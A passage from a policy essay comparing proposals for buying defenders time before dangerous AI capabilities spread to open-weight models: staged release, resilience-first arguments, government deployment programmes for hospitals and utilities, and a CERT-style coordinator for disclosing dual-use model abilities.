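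Bernardi and colleagues report that training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They also report that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3 used. Toner compares the problem to controlling nuclear weapons if they needed less uranium each year. Eventually the authorities would have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

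Toner thinks the buffer can be extended at both ends. Developers can slightly delay the spread of a capability, for example by keeping their newest models private, which she supports. Researchers can also forecast the capability earlier, so that preparation begins before the model exists. Forecasting matters more when preparation takes years. GLM-5.3 came only about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but people who followed the trends in 2025 could have started preparing much sooner.

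She gives biology as an example of a buffer that had already begun. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. If open models were only four months behind in biology, as in general ability, that buffer would have ended in mid-2025, or soon after the models crossed the threshold. The lag in biology may be much longer, as AISI's warning implies. Either way, a vaccine programme started at the time of OpenAI's warning would still be far from finished.

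Toner admits that the strategy might fail. Several dangerous capabilities could arrive at once, infrastructure companies might find their security too hard to change, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. In that last case there would be no buffer, because people would already have the weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical of restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue for resilience, meaning defences that work whichever models attackers have. They argue that nonproliferation fails as soon as one capable model escapes control, and that enforcing it would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. They also doubt that a model can reliably detect misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster. Email filters, browsers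 and banks are better placed to stop the fraud because they can check where a message comes from and what the sender wants.

This fits impersonation very well but software less well, because an attacker with a zero-day can get past many of those defences, and defenders can permanently fix some zero-days if only they have the best tools for a few months. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections also concern lasting control. A restriction that ends after four months needs no worldwide enforcement, although it does concentrate access while it lasts. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Toner less about the value of short delays than the argument over nonproliferation suggests. Bernardi and colleagues, who also put adaptation first, recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt.

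Ee and Kraprayoon worry that nobody will use the time that managed access provides. They compare it to Covid-19 lockdowns. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than Western ones and too few old people took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Open-source software has a milder form of the same problem, with a backlog of reported vulnerabilities that have not been fixed.

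Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government programme that would decide whom to help first, turn models into tools that a water company or hospital can run, and send engineers to install them. It would start with firms that protect many customers at once, such as cloud providers, and with essential services such as power and water. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on automatic patching tools for hospitals, and tests them on digital copies of hospital systems. But Ee and Kraprayoon say training skilled staff could take years, so most of this work would outlast any delay measured in months. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't.

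*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) aims to give defenders an earlier start with a proposal borrowed directly from software. A central coordinator, playing the role CERT/CC plays for software flaws, would receive compulsory or voluntary reports of evidence that a model has a dangerous ability. It would pass the important ones to the government agencies and companies that could respond.

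Such a coordinator would help most with the second condition, finding someone responsible. A laboratory that discovers its model can help with virology may not know which agencies, DNA suppliers and hospitals to tell. The coordinator could also start the preparation while the model is still in testing. But CERT/CC can send a flaw to a vendor that has the code and can change it, while a coordinator for AI would often write to people who each control a small part of the defence.

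Reporting would also have to cover any model whose release would end the delay, including open models. The White House's voluntary scheme reviews certain closed models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't yet apply to open ones. If an open-weight developer reports a dangerous ability only on the day it publishes the weights, the coordinator has no time to warn anyone.
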